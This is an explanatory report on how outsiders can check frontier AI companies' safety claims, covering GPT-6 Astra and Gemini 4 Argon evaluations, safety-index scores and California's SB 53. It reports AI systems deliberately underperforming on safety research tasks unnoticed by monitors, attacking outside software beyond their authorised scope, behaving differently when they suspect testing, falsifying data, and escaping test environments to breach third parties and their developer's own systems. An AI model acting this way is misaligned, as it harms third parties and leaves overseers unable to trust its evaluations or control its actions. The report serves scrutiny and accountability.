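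At launch, OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to try. Two months later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI had found the model quietly underperforming on safety research tasks, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

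### Did AISI's results contradict OpenAI's?

AISI tested Astra before its release but published its full results on September 28, more than three weeks after the launch. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a hard hacking exercise with a defined target would attack somebody else's software to get the answer. In the simulation, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be reachable. A supply-chain attack means slipping malicious code into a product that the real target depends on. Astra tried to deliver such code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

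OpenAI's own test modelled on the Hugging Face incident gave the opposite ranking.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits target | Services planted in the surrounding test system | Outside software projects, reached over the internet |
| Environment | Hard problems from an existing hacking benchmark | Simulation, with another AI model writing the responses |
| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
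| What counted | A substantial attack on the planted services | An attempt to deliver malicious code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29% |

Both results can be true, because a model may have learned to leave the test system alone without learning that an outside project is equally off limits. OpenAI had trained Astra against cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and OpenAI's test checked for a kind of failure the company already knew about. AISI based its scenarios on a different failure, which it had seen in an incident during its own testing.

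Neither set of figures estimates how often Astra would do this for a customer, because OpenAI picked unusually hard problems and AISI designed its scenarios to bring the behaviour out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI also turned off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they saw.

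Astra also often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, apparently more than the earlier models did. It sometimes cited the simulation as a reason an attack was acceptable. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody would be hurt, the 29% figure would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

AISI remained worried for three reasons. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also wrongly identified flaws in the simulation, in one case dismissing a 64-character string as fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Finally, the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

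On the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. When AISI added a line stating that anything not listed was out of scope, the worst attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort OpenAI's results too, and OpenAI warned in the card that good behaviour in a test may not reflect "true alignment". Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36% of 100 runs for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its evaluation, and at the highest effort setting Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's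 alignment either way.

The measurements are compatible, but AISI's contradict a broad reading of OpenAI's claim. OpenAI wrote without qualification that Astra was stronger at "staying within its authorized scope", which is true in OpenAI's tests but not in the situation AISI studied.

OpenAI disclosed the problem in its launch-day card, which summarised an earlier round of AISI's tests. The summary included 60 attacks in 499 runs and the more favourable finding that Astra never sabotaged safety research in AISI's simulations. (AISI made its simulation more realistic for the later round, so the two attack rates aren't comparable.) But the summary had no figures for Sol, and OpenAI left the attacks out of the seven-point overview at the top of the card, which is the part most people would read.

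### Why a disputed score matters for safety

Whether o3 solved 25% of a set of mathematics problems or 10% matters because companies use the same kinds of test to decide whether a model is dangerous. In those tests, companies have an incentive to get low scores, as Karnofsky acknowledged about Anthropic's old rules. They can lower a danger score by reversing the choices that inflate a capability score, such as by testing a weaker version of the model, allowing less computation, or counting only the first attempt.

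A company can do this without meaning to. Suppose FrontierMath had measured a dangerous skill and OpenAI had set a warning threshold of 20%. The December system would have crossed it and the released model would not have, although a determined user with enough money might have closed part of the gap by running the released model many times. The amount of computation matters here, as it does for GPT-5.5's hacking scores. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on computation even changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

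If a company published the version, the computation used and the number of attempts, readers could allow for most of this. A low danger score could still be wrong if the model deliberately underperformed, as Astra could do undetected when testers told it to.

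## What can outsiders check for themselves?

Outsiders can usually establish when a company published a safety report and what it had promised. They can sometimes establish how a model behaves, but rarely what the company knew when it decided to release the model. The table ranks the available evidence by how reliable it is for judging whether a company kept its word.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can prove | How it fails |
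|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dated documents and archived copies | When a company published something, and in what words | The date of a report isn't the date of the tests |
| 2 | Comparison of framework versions | That a company changed a rule, and how | It can't show the motive, or whether anyone followed the old rule |
| 3 | External evaluators' own reports | What a model did in tests the company didn't run | The company controls the access |
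| 4 | Independent tests of the public product | How the version customers use behaves | A refusal can look like inability |
| 5 | System cards | What the company says it tested and found | The company chooses what to include |
| 6 | Staff disclosures | That someone inside noticed a problem | They are partial, often anonymous and hard to confirm |
| 7 | Court records | What managers knew, if a case gets that far | Most so far contain only one side's allegations |

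Court records rank last only because the cases are new. Devin Kim's suit against xAI and New Mexico's suit over Grok's images both rest on allegations that no court has tested. If either case produces internal emails or sworn testimony about what xAI tested before a launch, that evidence would rank near the top. But companies can settle before such evidence comes out, and judges can seal documents.

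Staff accounts can warn outsiders of a problem before it appears in any published document. A lack of such accounts proves little, because contracts keep some people quiet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### What dates and old versions can prove

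Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published on April 16, 2025, didn't mention outside testing. On April 28 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without giving details, according to the timeline PauseAI compiled for its open letter. Anyone with copies of both versions can prove that Google added the reference later, but can't tell from them whether the testers had started work by April 16.

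Outsiders need old copies of a company's web pages, because the current site may not show when a document first appeared or what earlier versions said. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro card under June 27, 2025, which is the date of an update. A reader who took that for the first publication date would put Google's delay at 94 days instead of 22, and would miss the May version, in which Google first gave the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. Public web archives can supply the earlier versions, but only if someone saved the page at the right time.

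Outsiders can also use the same list to check, in part, whether Google released Gemini 3.5 without a safety report. It includes a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash dated May 19, 2026, so the model had at least a short one by then, even if the full report was still missing in July.

Outsiders can compare versions of a framework to look for changes that the company's own summary leaves out. Google DeepMind links to all four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024 to April 2026. In the latest one, published two months after the dispute over Deep Think, Google narrowed its duty to reassess updated models. The change log for that version has six entries but does not list this change. The closest entry is "Included more detail on our risk management process".

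### System cards and product tests

System cards are indispensable, even though the company writes them, because they contain details no outsider could collect. A reader can first check whether the company tested the model with its safeguards, without them, or both. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that companies need to report both, and that most report only one. Testing without safeguards measures how much harm the model could do if somebody got past them, and testing with safeguards measures how hard they are to get past. A reader who sees only the results with safeguards can't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one with a good filter. In their case study, GPT-4o had highly dangerous abilities and also complied with many harmful requests.

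*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, proposes a broader check. A reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex fails at the first step because OpenAI relied on the model's lack of long-range autonomy without having a robust test for that ability.

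Cards are most believable where they contain something the company would rather not publish, such as OpenAI's admission that Astra had become harder to monitor. Favourable results need more support from other sources.

Outsiders can test a public product without the company's permission. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, so the security firm SplxAI tested the model itself. It found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. This was useful evidence because OpenAI had disclosed little about the model, but SplxAI has a commercial interest in showing that companies need testing. A threefold increase could also be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The underlying rates and the exact prompts matter more than the ratio.

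### What limits external evaluators?

External evaluators can test things an ordinary customer can't, such as a version of the model with weaker refusals. For Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, Google gave outside groups several weeks of access through a chat window and a developer interface, and let them turn the safety filters down or off. But evaluators depend on the company for this access, and the terms can be much worse. Apollo Research had three days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra.

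A short test can miss rare failures. If an evaluator sees no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100, or 10,000 failures per million customer tasks. Automation helps evaluators measure rare failures. Apollo ran one task with Astra 10,000 times, enough to measure a rare behaviour in that situation. But automation doesn't help evaluators think of other situations to test.

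The company may also control what evaluators publish. METR disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, a condition it said hadn't applied to its other published reports. Companies have a legitimate interest in removing trade secrets and instructions for attacks, and OpenAI may not have changed the findings, but readers can't tell what METR would have written without the approval requirement. Evaluators should state whether the company could veto their conclusions or only remove confidential details.

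Even when evaluators are free to publish, readers may have to rely on the company's summary for the first weeks after launch. The UK AI Security Institute published its full results on Astra's unauthorised attacks 25 days after the release. Some companies don't even name the testers. After the release of Gemini 3, a commenter on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, complained about this and suggested that known testers confirm the basic facts on launch day and publish detailed reports later. This would take the company almost no effort, and it would protect testers from having their approval overstated.

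A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a harder problem, because more runs won't fix it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it takes the situation as real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, the evaluator will measure 1%. If it suspects one 95% of the time, the evaluator will measure 0.1%, and the model will look 20 times safer than it is in real use. An evaluator can separate out the runs in which the model mentions a test, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

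Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning without using the model. When reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers), they found new concerns that affected how far anyone could rely on the argument when making decisions. This kind of review only requires the company to publish its whole argument, not just the conclusion.

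### Scores for promises, frameworks and practice

Several groups have scored AI companies on the public evidence. Wang and colleagues scored how well companies kept their 2023 White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks companies published after the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute graded companies' wider safety practices.

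| Study | Companies | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators; evidence to December 31, 2024 | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Seven reviewers; 37 indicators; evidence to June 3, 2026 | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

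The two studies' percentages aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues took their indicators word for word from the commitments, which were often vague and easy to meet. Stelling and colleagues compared companies with the standards of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI's 83% was the highest score in the first study and Anthropic's 34% was the highest in the second, but the gap mostly reflects the difference in standards.

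Wang and colleagues counted only what each company had published itself, not news reports or leaks. They searched by hand and with an AI search engine, and gave a zero if they found no sufficient document. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero is also hardest to interpret in this area, because a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it.

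Stelling and her co-authors did the study at SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They divided their criteria into four areas, and the median company scored between 16% and 21% in each. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Companies promised to keep risks "acceptable" or to prevent "severe" harm without saying how to measure either. Unless a company states its limit, outsiders can't show that it has exceeded that limit or notice when it starts to accept more risk.

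In the study's scoring, a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would get 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic had documented something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies could copy these arrangements from other industries now. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 28%, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do it well.

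These numbers call for caution because the study scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Its criteria also came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so a low score partly measures how far a company differs from SaferAI's own ideal. But the study includes a quotation and reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

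The Future of Life Institute used more kinds of evidence than the other two, including benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Its reviewers graded six areas, including risk assessment and governance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Since the previous index, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

Five companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or the answers may have given reviewers more reasons to award marks. One indicator directly rewards taking part in the survey. Another covers whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how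 much these two indicators affected the results or how much the reviewers disagreed.

Scores based mainly on what a company publishes can't show whether it does what it has written. xAI's limit on dishonesty was the kind of measurable threshold that Stelling and colleagues found too rarely, and xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 despite it. A score is also a poor guide to how a company will handle a particular launch. OpenAI scored highest in the White House study, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, and about a month later it launched Deep Research 23 days before publishing the system card. These studies are most useful for finding what a company has never promised or disclosed, so that outsiders can ask about it at the next release.

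### Who had access to Gemini 4 Argon, and when?

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 is well suited to an outside audit because it happened in stages and Google published a long safety report. Below, a finding is "shown" if a dated document or an on-the-record statement settles it, "likely" if the evidence favors one conclusion, and "unknown" if the evidence cited doesn't settle it.

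| Date | Who had access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before September 30 | Google employees | Shown |
| September 30 | A small group of cybersecurity partners | Shown |
| Before the wider release | The US government, for voluntary pre-release testing | Likely |
| October 13 | Wider users, beginning with paying subscribers | Likely |

In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Google's Tulsee Doshi said many employees had relied on the model for their hardest coding and research problems "in recent weeks". Mills also reported that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process, which makes government access likely but doesn't establish what officials tested or found.

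The first outside users of Gemini 4 Argon came through Google's Fairwind Program for trusted cyber defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they got the model without its usual guardrails. Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), came out the same day they first got access and described the model as "rolling out soon". Google planned to widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. It published its launch post on October 13.

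Google published its safety material that day too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach, and Google's list dates the model card October 13. There was probably no earlier card, but as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the listed date could be that of an update. If there was no earlier card, Google published it 13 days after outsiders first got access and on the same day as the wider launch.

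Google probably broke no promise by waiting. The White House commitments cover public releases, and a private programme for selected defenders isn't one. The company's own framework sets no deadline for publishing a report. The delay also did less harm than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone with the free app could use within days.

Whether Google had assessed the model's dangerous abilities by September 30 is a separate question. Google normally requires such an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A footnote allows Google to skip the assessment for "low-risk external deployments", such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible body inside Google finds the remaining risk acceptable.

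The glossary defines a low-risk deployment as a small, private release to particular groups or organisations. This definition applies whether or not the safeguards are on, so a powerful hacking model without safeguards could count as low-risk because few people have it. That may be reasonable for vetted defenders, who need a model that doesn't refuse to look for flaws. But an attacker who took over one of their accounts would get the model without safeguards.

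Google said it would widen access after more testing, so some testing remained on September 30. It is unknown whether the remaining testing included the dangerous-ability assessment, or whether Google used the exception.

### Does the safety report cover every threshold?

Google set seven thresholds in its April framework. Five are critical levels, where a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The other two are "tracked" levels, where the harm could be significant but less than severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections that match the seven thresholds as follows.

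| Threshold in the April framework | Place in the safety report | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, critical level | Its own assessment | Shown |
| The same weapons, tracked level | Its own assessment | Shown |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | Its own assessment | Shown |
| Harmful manipulation | Its own assessment | Shown |
| Stealth and awareness of its situation, tracked level | Tracked-level assessment under "Loss of Control" | Likely |
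| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | Critical-level assessment under "Loss of Control" | Likely |
| Full automation of any team improving Google's AI | Critical-level assessment under "Loss of Control" | Likely |

The last three are only "likely" because Google groups them under a different name in the report. The match is close, though, since the framework has just one tracked level in that area. Google also assesses the risks from AI research separately in the report. Its first finding is headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and its second is that some parts of the research are becoming automated but people remain involved. So Google probably judged Argon to be below both research thresholds.

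This is a large improvement on the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which listed tests for dangerous abilities but not their results. Google also discusses whether Argon recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in the weapons assessment, where hidden knowledge could mislead testers most.

A report can cover a risk without assessing it well. In Google's report, the assessment against the manipulation threshold takes up about eleven pages, and the one against the cyber threshold takes up about two. Length is a crude measure of quality, and Google discusses cyber threats, outside tests and safeguards elsewhere in the report. But Google gave the model to cyber defenders first and advertised it for that work, so an expert checking the report should probably start with the two pages on the cyber threshold.

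### What did outside testers contribute?

Google's report has a general section on independent safety testing and another in each of the three areas of misuse. These sections show that outsiders tested the model for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The sections in the three areas are only a page or two each, so they are probably Google's summaries rather than the testers' full reports.

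It is unknown whether outsiders also tested for loss of control. The assessment of the loss-of-control thresholds has no section on independent testing, although the general section may cover it. It is also unknown whether the outside tests were finished before the Fairwind partners got access, and whether the testers could publish without Google's approval.

The Fairwind partners shouldn't count as safety evaluators, because they had access to Argon to find flaws in other software. Kovacs reports Google's claim that Argon found a critical flaw in a product hospitals use worldwide, which is evidence of the model's ability. Finding out whether Argon would exceed its instructions, or help an attacker who posed as a defender, would require different tests.

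### How did the performance claims hold up?

Google wrote in its launch post that Argon outperformed "other frontier models". The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) checked this against Google's own chart, for which Google chose the tests. Argon had the highest score outright in 13 of 19 rows, tied in one and was behind in five. Google ran Argon's test itself in ten of the rows.

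The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run site, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as its judge here, and Anthropic's models were among the rivals in the chart, so its count is more a lead to check than a reliable finding. The news site Mashable had counted 14 top scores among 18 results, so the two sites disagreed even on the number of rows, which anyone can check by looking at the chart.

The one outside check was the Vals Index, an independent ranking of AI models, where Argon came first with 68.90, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.04. Google had left Sonnet 5.5 off its chart. Argon's lead on the index is only likely, because the figures come through the same AI-run site, and a customer couldn't learn much from a margin of less than two points about which model would do better at a particular job.

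On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests, and Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate. The sources were anonymous, as Mills noted, and it is not known whether the employees were right. Their complaint could be compatible with the chart, because a model can do well on benchmarks and still disappoint people who use it every day.

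None of this helps outsiders judge whether Argon was safe to release. It would help most if Google published the date on which it accepted the risk of giving the Fairwind partners an unguarded model, and listed the tests it had finished by then.

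## Have laws and investigations made the promises enforceable?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own published safety framework or to release a new frontier model without a safety report. But by early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty under the law, and it did not cover the year's best-known incident. Officials who acted against AI companies mostly used older laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.

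### What SB 53 requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

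The law also sets the deadline that the White House and Seoul commitments left out. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the launch of a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card counts if it contains this information. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the full text for five years.

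SB 53 forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Meta's claim about Llama 4's ranking would fall outside this rule because it didn't concern catastrophic risk. Google first said that tests of the older Gemini 3 Pro already covered Deep Think, which is closer to the kind of statement the rule is meant to cover. If a court considered that statement, much would depend on whether it was an honest mistake.

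Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, so a company could have reported an incident in 2026 without the public knowing.

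The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A single fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, even for the smallest company the law counts as large. The law doesn't specify whether a report that is two weeks late is one violation or a separate violation for each day. For most of these companies, the publicity and legal costs would probably hurt more than the fine.

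SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 might not have covered Devin Kim, who worked on refining Grok, even if xAI had fired him after the law took effect.

### Have companies met the deadline?

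The deadline depends on when a company "deploys" a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. This definition is stricter than most of the companies' own promises, because a paid early-access programme can count as deployment.

| Release | First outside users | Safety report | What the answer depends on |
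|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | February 12, 2026 | February 19 | Whether this was a new or "substantially modified" model |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14 | Whether SpaceXAI had published the required summary elsewhere |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3 | On time |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | October 13 | Whether access for cyber defenders was deployment |

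Grok 4.5 looks like the clearest breach. Customers had it six days before the card appeared, and the law has no exception for "early access".

Argon is a closer case. Google broke no promise by waiting until October 13, but the law may have required a report on September 30, because the first partners received the model to find flaws in other companies' software rather than to evaluate it. But Google may have published the required summary somewhere else.

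All this assumes that the models passed the limit of 10^26 operations. A transparency report doesn't have to state how much computation the developer used, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a model. A company that learned to train better models with less computation could lead the industry and remain outside the law. The legislature seems to have expected such problems, because it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can check who is covered.

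### Companies write the rules they must follow

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly analysis called the new bill a "very light-touch approach". The law requires each framework to describe how the company "approaches" the ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company must explain how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't have to use them before any particular launch.

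This is the law's central weakness, and it shows up in three ways. First, OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate framework for legal purposes and left many of their more detailed commitments in voluntary policies.

Companies also decide when an update is big enough to need a new report. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has been "substantially modified", so whether Google owed a report on Deep Think depends heavily on Google's own definition.

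Finally, a company can change its rules around a launch. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change a few weeks later. This requirement makes silent changes illegal, which improves on a purely voluntary policy, but the explanation may come too late to affect the release.

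Companies also have an incentive to be vague. xAI's limit on dishonesty is a number, so a prosecutor could easily show that a model had exceeded it. A breach of OpenAI's promise to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" would be much harder to prove, so a lawyer advising a company on its next framework would probably prefer OpenAI's wording.

Defenders of this arrangement say legislators would write worse rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that lawmakers should begin with mandatory transparency, because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". The history of testing supports this. By April 2026 OpenAI had stopped using one set of hacking puzzles on its new model because they were no longer a useful test of it. If a 2025 law had required those puzzles,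 companies would still have to run them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments may fix bad policies in place if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies to design and disclose their own practices and lets public bodies check the results. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned after the veto.

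The Carnegie writers know the subject well, though some now have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen works at the California office that receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI.

So far the law has done more to support trust than to verify that companies keep their promises. It gives the state reports and a right to sue, but it doesn't create routine inspections or let any official stop a launch. The argument for flexibility is a good reason to let companies choose their tests, but a much weaker reason to let them change a rule before publishing the change. California could require companies to publish any loosening of their frameworks before the next release and still let them choose their tests.

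### New York, Illinois and Europe

AEI reports that New York and Illinois have enacted laws that, like California's SB 53, center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and her co-authors trace both laws to SB 53. New York's RAISE Act gives companies much less time to report an incident than SB 53 does and sets a higher penalty for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

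The European Union relies on its binding AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
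| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European code is more demanding about content. Signatories must state in advance what level of risk they will accept, and they must normally bring in independent evaluators. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put the model on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more working days to send the full one.

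But the code gives the public less information than California's SB 53 does. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. SB 53 is therefore more useful to a customer deciding whether to trust a new model on launch day. The code gives regulators a better way to check whether the company did the work, and they can impose a fine large enough to matter even to a very large company.

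### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53

OpenAI itself disclosed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Politico reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
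- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, comes about and causes harm.
- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the last situation could apply. It arguably does, since the models escaped an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. But exploiting a flaw in a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and OpenAI was deliberately testing how well the models could hack. The legislature wrote the law with disasters in mind and left out near misses that might warn people of them.

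On August 21, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by amending SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

OpenAI deserves credit for asking for a rule that would have covered its own failure. But it defines a serious incident narrowly, as model conduct capable of getting past "a third party's security controls" and compromising that party's confidential information.

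This definition would leave out some later incidents. By late September, news organisations were reporting that OpenAI's agents had tried to breach four more targets and had got into an Australian government website. The Australian case would probably meet the definition, because the database held health information. In October an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These two incidents might not meet the definition, because neither seems to have exposed anything confidential, but people would reasonably want to hear about both. The definition also wouldn't cover an attack by a company's models on the company itself, which California says has happened at OpenAI.

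### What the authorities have done

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident at the beginning of September. He already had some leverage over OpenAI. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Such an agreement may be easier to enforce than a published framework, because the company can't rewrite it alone.

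Bonta followed up at the end of the month with a subpoena to OpenAI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

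According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that a large group of experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. Outsiders could not have discovered either of these things. But the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents, and of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state got so little with subpoenas, journalists are unlikely to get more by asking.

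OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This is a fair point about the technology, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI's, but it doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also looking at what companies told the public. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). It asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, and it plans to make executives testify. The agency had opened the investigation in the summer and meant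 to seek information from METR too, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC.

Four advocacy groups tried a similar route on November 12, when they filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development. They couldn't sue under SB 53, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The Unfair Competition Law allows private suits, but only by plaintiffs who have lost money or property, which these groups may struggle to show.

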